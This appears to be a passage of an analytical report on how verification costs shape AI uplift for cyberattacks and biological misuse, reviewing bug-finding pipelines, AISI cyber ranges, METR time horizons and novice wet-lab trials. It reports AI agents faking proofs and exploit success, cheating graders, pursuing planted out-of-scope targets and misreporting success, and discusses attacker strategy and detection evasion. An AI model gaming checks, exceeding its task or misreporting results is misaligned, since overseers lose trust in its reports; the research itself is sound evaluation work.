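When a model searches real software for flaws, it can report some that don't exist, and someone has to check which reports are correct. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on about 3,300 lines of code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The code contained a serious flaw that he had already found by hand. He ran the same request 100 times and counted 8 runs that found the flaw, 66 that reported no flaw, and 28 false reports. (These figures add up to 102.) Only about 22% of the reports were correct, even though he had told the model to report nothing rather than a false flaw.

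Given about 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. But among the other reports, Heelan noticed a real flaw he had not known about. He put the ratio of useful to useless output in this case at about 1 to 50. The model could not run code, so he had to check the reports himself.

When many reports are false, the person checking them can also miss correct ones. Heelan later realized that his own fix for the original flaw was inadequate, and that some of o3's reports had described the problem. He doubted that he would have read every report carefully enough to notice, given how many were false.

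Since then, defenders have built systems that test a suspected flaw before a person reads the report. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one for the Firefox browser. When Mozilla had earlier models such as GPT-4 read its code and point out flaws, false reports made the method impractical on a large scale. In the newer system, the model writes and runs a test meant to trigger the suspected flaw, and drops the idea if the test doesn't trigger it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found 271 security bugs this way that Mozilla fixed in a single release.

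Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* quotes a Mozilla engineer who had seen fewer than 15 false positives in total. Most came from tests that changed the conditions, for example by turning on a setting meant only for testing, so the flaw existed on the test machine but not in an ordinary user's browser. The engineer said the filtering works when there is "a clearly defined success condition". Memory errors are ideal because a standard tool detects them automatically.

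Confirmation can be unreliable when AI agents do it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyPoC*, collected 1,214 bug reports that an AI agent had written about seven large programs, and only 48 of them (4%) were true. They also gave coding agents 96 true and 96 false reports, half of each written by people, and asked them to produce a working proof of each bug or reject the report. Anthropic's Claude Code offered a supposed proof for 96% of the false reports, and OpenAI's Codex did so for 85%. Some of these proofs only imitated the program they were supposed to test.

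The researchers' own system, AnyPoC, used the same models but divided the work among agents. One examines the report, another writes the proof, and a third reruns the proof in a fresh copy of the program without seeing the second agent's reasoning. The Claude version rejected 85% of the false reports, and the Codex version rejected 96%. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 on all 192 reports show what the extra checking cost. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

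| | Claude Code alone | AnyPoC with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs offered | 186 | 82 |
| Valid proofs | 43 | 62 |
| Computing cost per report | $2.42 | $5.02 |
| Computing cost per valid proof | $10.81 | $15.55 |
| Proofs to inspect per valid one | 4.3 | 1.3 |

The additional checking raised the share of valid proofs from 23% to 76%. It also raised the computing cost per valid proof, so it saves money only if inspecting a proof costs more than about $1.60. The cost of having a person inspect a proof would easily exceed that. If another cheap program could inspect proofs without errors, an attacker might spend less by using the agent without the additional checking.

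The 76% depends on half of the reports in the test being true, but only 4% were true in the original pool. At the rates in the test, about 39% of the reports that the Codex version accepted from that pool would be real, and about 17% of those the Claude version accepted. That is still much better than 4%, but the accepted reports would need another check. AnyPoC had also already rejected half of the false reports in the test, so the results may overstate how well it works. But the Codex version did just as well on the other half, rejecting 47 of 48 false reports written by people.

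Running an exploit doesn't show that it works if the model's own code determines what counts as success. In *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026), models from 2025 wrote proof-of-concept exploits for 20 known flaws in Java software. In 338 runs, 116 exploits passed the automatic checks, but only 65 reached the flawed code. Some of the others attacked an imitation of the vulnerable program that they contained, and some printed a success message whatever happened. The share of genuine exploits rose from 42% to 67% when the checks required the exploit to reach a suspected location in the real code, although the researchers changed the models' instructions at the same time. An attacker would probably discover that an exploit worked only on an imitation by trying it on the actual program before the live attack, so the false success would waste only that attempt.

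Better-designed checks leave few errors of this kind. *SmartPoC* (2025) covers flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that control cryptocurrency. A model inserts tests into the code, but the final verdict depends on what happens when the code runs. Experts agreed with more than 98% of the confirmations.

### Real, but is it dangerous?

Even a confirmed flaw may be of little use to an attacker. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on a program that gives selected defenders access to Mythos Preview and also searches open-source software for flaws. By May, outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had reviewed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be both real and that severe, so the model was much better at finding flaws than at judging their severity.

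*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, disputes how much the program has achieved. By November, Anthropic was reporting that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, and VulnCheck questioned how this fitted with the many findings marked as duplicates or withdrawn. The duplicates are consistent with the figure because Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as real even if someone else has already reported it. But the percentage covers only the findings that firms have reviewed, out of the 37,966 the model has produced.

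Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a harder case for Anthropic. Its maintainers had published 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to them. They had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity, and not yet decided on nine. Curl is unusually well tested, so it may have few serious flaws left to find, and a rejected report can still describe an ordinary bug, a distinction Stenberg (2026) draws in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. Stenberg, who leads the curl project, says that the reports he receives are now mostly high quality, but that AI is "still weak at understanding security context". Each report takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer than obvious nonsense did.

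Other published figures omit the data needed to judge how common false reports are. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings from a system called MDASH to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. According to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*, the same system found all 21 flaws planted in a test program with no false positives, but Microsoft did not publish a false-positive rate for the system's other work.

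An attacker can use the same methods. Anthropic says the human effort of verifying, reporting and fixing flaws now limits progress, but an attacker doesn't have to report or fix flaws and can stop at the first useful one. A high share of false reports is therefore less of a burden to an attacker than to a maintainer who must answer every one.

Attackers have to turn a flaw into a working exploit, a step defenders often skip. Mozilla rates many bugs as serious based on the type of crash they cause, without building an exploit, and says that taking over Firefox generally requires combining several flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which it takes as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. But the count may also be low because defenders fixed many of the flaws before anyone could use them, and it leaves out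 attacks that nobody detected.

### When failures cost little

In 2025, replying to a reader who doubted that models could analyze code, Heelan wrote that with a way to verify solutions, "it doesn't matter if the LLM generates 99% nonsense". But an attacker's costs depend heavily on how the solutions are verified. Heelan's own results had one useful report for every 50 useless ones, which means about 51 checks per real flaw. Those checks would cost about $5 in total if they were automatic and cost ten cents each, but about $5,000 if an expert had to spend an hour on each report at $100 an hour.

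Heelan later explained more fully that an attacker can replace hackers with computing power if the agent has somewhere to search for a solution and a fast, accurate way to check it, both without human help. Exploit writing meets both conditions, and the agent can do all its searching offline and use only the finished exploit. He cautions that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox. Harder software might require a much larger search, but failed attempts would still reveal nothing to the defender.

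Being able to retry easily after a failure doesn't help an attacker if there is no vulnerability to find. Mozilla had already redesigned part of Firefox to close off one way of escaping the browser's sandbox, which confines the code that a website runs. Its logs from the AI search showed many attempts to escape that way, and the redesign blocked them. Mozilla ran these attempts on its own machines and could repeat them freely, but repeating them did not help.

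### When a failure alerts someone

To get into a live system, move through the network, keep access and take data out, an agent has to do some of its searching in the real environment, where, Heelan points out, one wrong action can get it detected and removed. The attacker then loses the target, and perhaps the whole operation, and has to pay for another attempt. A failed exploit may also show defenders which flaw to fix.

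An easy check on the result comes too late to help here, and small risks add up. Suppose an agent takes 30 actions inside a network, each with an independent 3% chance of alerting the defenders. It goes unnoticed about 40% of the time. If a better model halves the risk per action, that rises to about 64%. Wei and colleagues allow the attacker only one attempt in such settings, which is a simplification, since many login pages allow a few mistakes.

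Attackers can rehearse on a copy of the target. Wei and colleagues suggest that attackers could build this copy from information gathered beforehand. Rehearsal works best for software that the attacker can install, because the copy is then nearly identical to the original.

A company's network is harder to copy. The attacker may know which programs it uses but not how its administrators have configured them, which alarms are on or how quickly the staff respond. Suppose an attack works every time on the copy but fails on the target if the two differ in an important way. If there is a 70% chance that the copy is close enough, more practice on it cannot raise the chance of success above 70%. To do better, the attacker has to learn more about the real network, and looking around inside it can set off an alarm. The agent can also rehearse how to react to surprises, which should help even with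 an imperfect copy, but Heelan says his experiments provide less information about such skills.

Heelan suggests looking for evidence in the work of the engineers who keep large computer networks running, where some mistakes are also permanent, such as deleting a live database. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated this work. He argues that if companies start to sell agents that do it successfully with general-purpose models, the same models are more likely to be able to operate inside a network that they have broken into.

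## How often AI agents now complete cyberattacks in tests

When Heelan wrote in January 2026, no model had completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. Several have since, and two OpenAI models have completed a much harder one in every run that finished. The same models still fail most of the time on other hacking tasks.

### From 3 runs in 10 to 12 in 12

The institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for people or models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. A full attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps,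 succeeding in 3 of 10 runs.

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across the ten runs, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. If the agent had been equally likely to fail at every step, they would have averaged about 12, which suggests that some of the later steps were probably harder than the rest. AISI also capped each run at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The model was still making progress as it approached the cap, so the cap may have caused some of the failures.

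A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. No model had completed that range before. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

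AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate weakness for the model to find, and it follows many recommended security practices. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and must gain administrative control of the part used for research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

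GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

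Because every completed run succeeded, the cost per run is also the cost per success. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero did not indicate how close the next model would come to succeeding every time. Counting completed steps, as AISI did on The Last Ones, can give more warning.

### How the test conditions affect the success rate

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, so the results describe an attacker who has already got past those safeguards. An attack using the public version can also fail because the model refuses to help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

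The simulated machines ran software that automatically looks for malicious activity, but no person or AI was watching the network or responding to alarms. Active defenders would make a long run riskier for an attacker. As an invented example, suppose they had a 50% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder in every ten hours of activity. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would then go unstopped about 34% of the time, and one as long as GPT-6 Astra's about 5% of the time. The two models have the same success rate in the test, but GPT-6.2 Astra would be far more dangerous against a watched network because it is faster. This calculation treats every hour as visible to defenders, although an agent may spend many of those hours analyzing data on its own machine, where they can't see it.

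The agents also started with more access than AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Without this mistake, an agent that could break into those machines only half the time would complete the whole attack at most half the time. But real networks also contain configuration mistakes that attackers can exploit.

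Some other features made the range easier to attack than many real targets. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network was also small and had no cloud services, forgotten old systems or real users. However, attackers often get in through old systems and careless users, so their absence may have made the task harder.

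Zorz adds that AISI expects the results to improve with better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guiding the agent. AISI measured how often the models completed attacks autonomously, but it did not measure uplift, meaning how much they would help a human attacker.

### What 12 successes in 12 runs can prove

A perfect score in a small number of runs does not mean that the error rate is zero. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 12 successes in 12 independent runs is p^12. The usual 95% confidence interval excludes values of *p* so low that a result this good would occur less than 2.5% of the time. Solving p^12 = 0.025 gives p = 0.735, so the results are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, or an error rate as high as 26%. The same method gives these ranges for the other results:

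| Range and model | Successful runs | True success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (May) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 could easily be luck. If both versions had the same true success rate, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is some further evidence that it was better. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is much too large to be due to chance, even with so few runs.

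How much the uncertainty matters depends on what the attacker needs. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 74%, each success would cost about $227 instead of $168, which would hardly deter an attacker who can try again. But an attacker who needs ten intrusions in a row without a failure would manage it only about 5% of the time at that rate, compared with 90% of the time at a 99% success rate. Showing that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time would take about 370 runs without a failure, which would cost about $62,000 at $168 each.

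More runs on Zero Energy would also provide little evidence about other networks, since all 12 runs were on that one network. An agent may always succeed on one network and always fail on another, just as repeated runs at the same task in METR's records usually had the same result. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third.

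### Where the same model still fails

Results are uneven in tests on a wider range of targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing firm Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of hacking tests. FrontierCyber uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench tests whole multi-stage attacks, and Atomic Challenges tests narrower skills.

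| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and failed the other 62%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular predicted how difficult each challenge would be, but its predictions only loosely match the models' results. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

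On CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 scenarios, although its average success rate was 59%. An attacker who can retry would therefore do considerably better than that average.

Evasion, which means avoiding detection by security tools, did not improve. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in the other two categories, so the two Atomic challenges it never solved must both be evasion challenges. This matters for interpreting Zero Energy, where nobody was watching for the intruder. A model can become much better at breaking in but no better at staying hidden, which may limit its success against an alert defender.

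OpenAI's results vary just as widely. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen material about these flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 39.0% on the new set and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test.

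noze treats the gap between 100% and 39% as a measure of how much the newer flaws matter. Some of the gap may come from memory of the older flaws, but the newer ones may also simply be harder. Both scores come from a version with special access for security work, not the default product. For an attacker, 39% is also a less serious obstacle than it sounds, because they can test an exploit privately and try again.

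Irregular concludes that the abilities it observed did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI, which rates the model "Critical" for cyber risk, describes experts using it to break out of a hardened browser and take control of the underlying computer. These findings are compatible because Irregular was measuring how often the model succeeds on a fixed set of challenges, while OpenAI was looking for evidence that the model could do this at all. Experts directed OpenAI's assessment, and one success was enough to show that it could.

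### Success half the time and success 80% of the time

METR's measurements show how much shorter tasks must be for agents to complete them reliably. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both from METR's data file, which METR last updated in May 2026:

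| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The 80% horizon is about 4 to 10 times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, as in the half-life model that Ord withdrew, it would be only about three times shorter. The two measures can also rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the estimated 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the estimates are too uncertain to confirm either difference. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 8.5 to 55.1 hours.

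METR's curve implies that the early version of Mythos Preview would complete a 20-hour task about 47% of the time, which is consistent with AISI's early results of 3 successes in 10 runs on The Last Ones.

Extending the same curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR does not publish a 99% figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Very small differences in difficulty could therefore move the 99% horizon anywhere between 2 and 30 minutes.

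Models have improved since May. METR's latest report is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the report found that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

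METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so both are getting longer but the gap between them is not closing. If both continue to double every 3.6 months, then in about 7 to 12 months the best models will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that today's best models complete half the time. A low success rate on a long attack may therefore not last much longer than a year.

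These forecasts may not apply outside tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, but often neither is true of work inside an unfamiliar company network.

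### When a recorded success isn't real

A success rate does not measure how often an agent claims a success it has not achieved. It can also include false successes if the agent fooled the automatic check. Metavert cites a METR report on models tested in February and March 2026. Reviewers examined runs that had passed the automatic check on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Someone relying on that check would need, on average, at least about 1.2 apparent successes for each real one.

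METR (2026) found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not give a reliable time horizon for the model. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

For misuse, neither the lowest nor the highest figure is quite right. An agent that tricks a grader into accepting a fake result has given an attacker nothing, but one that reaches the real goal by a forbidden route has done what the attacker wants. Evaluators would have to sort the cheating runs by whether the agent achieved something an attacker could use.

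GPT-6 Astra seems less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take forbidden shortcuts. OpenAI gave both models very difficult or impossible exploit tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems, outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Cheating is therefore less likely to have inflated GPT-6 Astra's scores, but the test did not measure whether the models reported their results honestly.

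False reports hinder an attacker less as success rates rise, because there are fewer failures to misreport. Suppose an agent reports every real success but also claims success in 45% of its failures, as Advani's customer-service agents did in airline conversations. About 45% of its success claims would be true at GPT-5.6 Sol's 27% success rate on CyScenarioBench, and about 76% would be true at GPT-6 Astra's 59%. The attacker would then need about 1.3 checks per real success instead of 2.2, even though the agent misreports the same share of its failures.

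## Errors and checking in biological misuse trials

A hacker can often test an exploit in seconds on a private copy of the target, but someone trying to make a biological weapon has to run physical experiments. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* draws a similar contrast between mathematics, where people can check ideas rigorously without experiments, and biology, where most advances depend on laboratory work. A model's errors should therefore hinder an attacker more in biology than in hacking. Trials with novices partly support this, although they used older models and rarely required participants to check outputs themselves.

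### Why checks cost more in biology

Experiments take days or weeks. Suppose an attempt and its check together take two weeks, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Someone who runs one attempt at a time can make four in eight weeks and has about a 34% chance of at least one success. An agent that could test an exploit every minute at the same success rate would almost certainly succeed within the first hour. Biological attempts can run in parallel, but each needs its own materials and someone to tend it. A failed experiment usually alerts nobody, so the attacker can start again, although buying more materials may attract attention.

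The result also takes skill to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A failed experiment doesn't produce an error message as a crashed program does, so a novice has to work out whether the model gave bad advice, they followed good advice badly, or the materials were faulty.

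Nobody can find out whether a biological weapon would harm people as intended without harming people. The attacker has to rely on substitute tests, and a product can clearly pass those and still fail in use.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, illustrates both the delay in checking results and the risk of a false success. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular peptide. Five had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. The work took three days, and the first two generally ended with an overnight wait to see whether that day's step had worked. Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished.

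The researchers then used a sensitive instrument to test for the product itself. One apparent success in each group failed this final test, so only five of the seven were real. A novice working alone without the instrument could not have told which five. The groups were far too small to show whether ChatGPT helped.

The pilot also includes some observations of how novices react to a model's mistakes. In an earlier version of the experiment, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT with voice and video, which often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. These invented details caused substantial confusion. A novice who can't find the button may wonder whether they have the wrong machine. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but people then lost time reading its long replies. The researchers proposed studying how AI changes novices' reactions to errors, but did not measure this.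 They also had an expert help anyone who got stuck, which an attacker working alone could not count on.

### Aum Shinrikyo's biological program

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran a biological weapons program for years without finding out that its products did not work. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the program partly from interviews with former members in prison. The cult had money, laboratories and a program leader with graduate training in biology. In the early 1990s, members released material that they hoped would kill many people, but it caused no known deaths. According to one account, a member fell into a tank of the product and nearly drowned but did not become ill. That was strong evidence that the material was harmless, yet the program continued.

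It is still unclear exactly what went wrong. The cult may have started with unsuitable material, made mistakes in production, spread the product badly, or some combination of these. A release that harms nobody doesn't show which of these caused the failure, so even a full-scale attack was a poor way to check for errors. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, which killed people in 1994 and 1995.

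This happened long before language models, and one case cannot establish how often such programs fail for lack of a check. But it shows that a group with money, persistence and a relevant degree may still not notice a failure. A user might learn from a reliable model which test to run, while false reports of success from an unreliable one could make a group more confident in a useless product.

### The Active Site trial

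*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by the research nonprofit Active Site. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks. Together, the tasks used low-risk materials to model viral reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

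Participants received goals but no instructions. They chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
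| Typical attempts needed for cell culture | 3 | 4 |

The difference on the main measure could easily be due to chance. Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A positive effect is more likely than not, but the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to success being more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

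The people with models did get further in the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with models also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average. The models seem to have been most useful for getting started and for following routine procedures.

### Faster requests, but no more accurate

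The effect of errors is more direct in one core task, where participants had to decide which materials they needed before starting the laboratory work. The models frequently recommended the wrong ones. Participants with models submitted their first request sooner than the control group, but their requests were correct about as often. In terms of the cost formula, the models reduced the time an attempt took without making it more likely to succeed.

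The head start doesn't seem to have helped participants reach the right answer sooner, even though they could submit another request after a wrong one. The two groups made their first correct requests at similar rates over the eight weeks, so whatever time the models saved at the start was lost before participants had the right materials.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. The surveys fit this explanation. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The model users had apparently learned that the advice was unreliable, but a novice can know that some of the advice is wrong without knowing which part to ignore.

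Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video of a procedure can instruct novices and also let them roughly check their own work against it. The models could have helped with such checks too, since they could examine photographs, but 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded an image. Participants who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and those who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at it either.

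In the trial, staff did much of the checking for participants. They measured samples with laboratory instruments, without knowing which group each sample came from, and applied criteria set by the researchers. An attacker would have to obtain the instruments, choose the criteria and interpret the readings. Participants also did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Novices working alone would probably complete even fewer tasks, but the effect on uplift is harder to predict, because models might help them design good checks or might misread the results.

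### What the transcripts revealed

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND that undermines the explanation that few participants finished this task because they lacked hands-on skill. The original figures suggested that explanation because 60 people in the model group had requested materials for the task and 56 of them had requested the correct ones, but only 12 had completed it.

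Many of the 56, however, had asked for several items, only some of which were correct. The researchers checked participants' laboratory notebooks and found that, in their last attempt, 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination of materials and another four had used the right materials with the wrong method. These 31 people would have failed however carefully they worked. Of the other 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

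If a better model had led all 60 to the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the whole model group, compared with the 18% of the internet group who completed it in the trial. Errors in this one decision could have hidden a substantial uplift. The calculation is probably too optimistic, since the people who chose well may also have been better at the laboratory work. The recount covers only the model group, so it does not show whether people using the internet made the same mistakes less often. The recount also casts doubt on the finding that the two groups' requests were correct equally often, because the original measure counted many mixed requests as correct.

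Someone could also have worked out the choice of materials and method on a computer before doing any laboratory work. A knowledgeable person could have caught the mistake easily, but many novices learned only that an experiment had failed, and some may never have traced the failure to this choice. So the effort of checking depends on the user as well as the field. Checking was also hard for the evaluators. In its account of what it learned from helping to run the trial, METR says one unsolved difficulty was going through hundreds of pages to notice where models gave wrong advice.

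### Better answers on written tests

Novices gain much more from models when answering questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the company Scale AI and SecureBio that used eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without scientific backgrounds worked on the written tests, with and without models, and 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on longer coding problems. They could spend up to 13 hours on the most demanding tasks and use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

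The study's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models still got more than four out of five answers wrong. The researchers label the interval around the 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) as an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of right to wrong answers, whereas accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly 3.5.

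On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts scored 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models, so this does not show that the novices understood virology better. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored 33% and the novices with models scored 25%.

Models working alone scored 49% on that molecular biology test, about twice the score of novices who used models. The same pattern appeared on most of the tests. The novices may have asked their questions badly, relied on weaker models or rejected correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that participants often deferred to the models, and those who deferred more tended to do better. But 83% of participants tried to verify the models' answers, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

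Attempts to verify answers may therefore have lowered some scores. A check that rejects right answers as often as wrong ones adds work without improving accuracy, and a novice checking a hard virology question may do little better. Novices with models did outperform the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, scoring 28% compared with 21%. However, the researchers stopped collecting data for that test early because some participants had found questions from it online.

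Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. When they said they were 100% sure, people with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. The models somewhat improved people's judgment of their own answers, but someone who acted only on answers they felt certain about would still have been wrong more often than not.

Models can correct a user's errors as well as cause them. The researchers used a language model to classify the written responses, and the share classified as showing major error correction was 37 percentage points higher among people with models. The interval is wide (6 to 67 points), and only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help.

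In one virology task, novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. The researchers suggest that the models gave no advantage because everyone had received the scientific paper containing the key information. Models may add little when people already have a trustworthy source. But this result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

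Zhang and colleagues also raise the possibility of deliberately giving wrong answers instead of refusing. A determined user can easily recognize a refusal and will look for another route, whereas a plausible but misleading answer could waste their time and increase their confidence. This would work best where checks are slow and expensive. But it could also mislead legitimate researchers, and an attacker who compared several models might notice that their answers disagree. The study did not test the idea.

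### What an answer key leaves out

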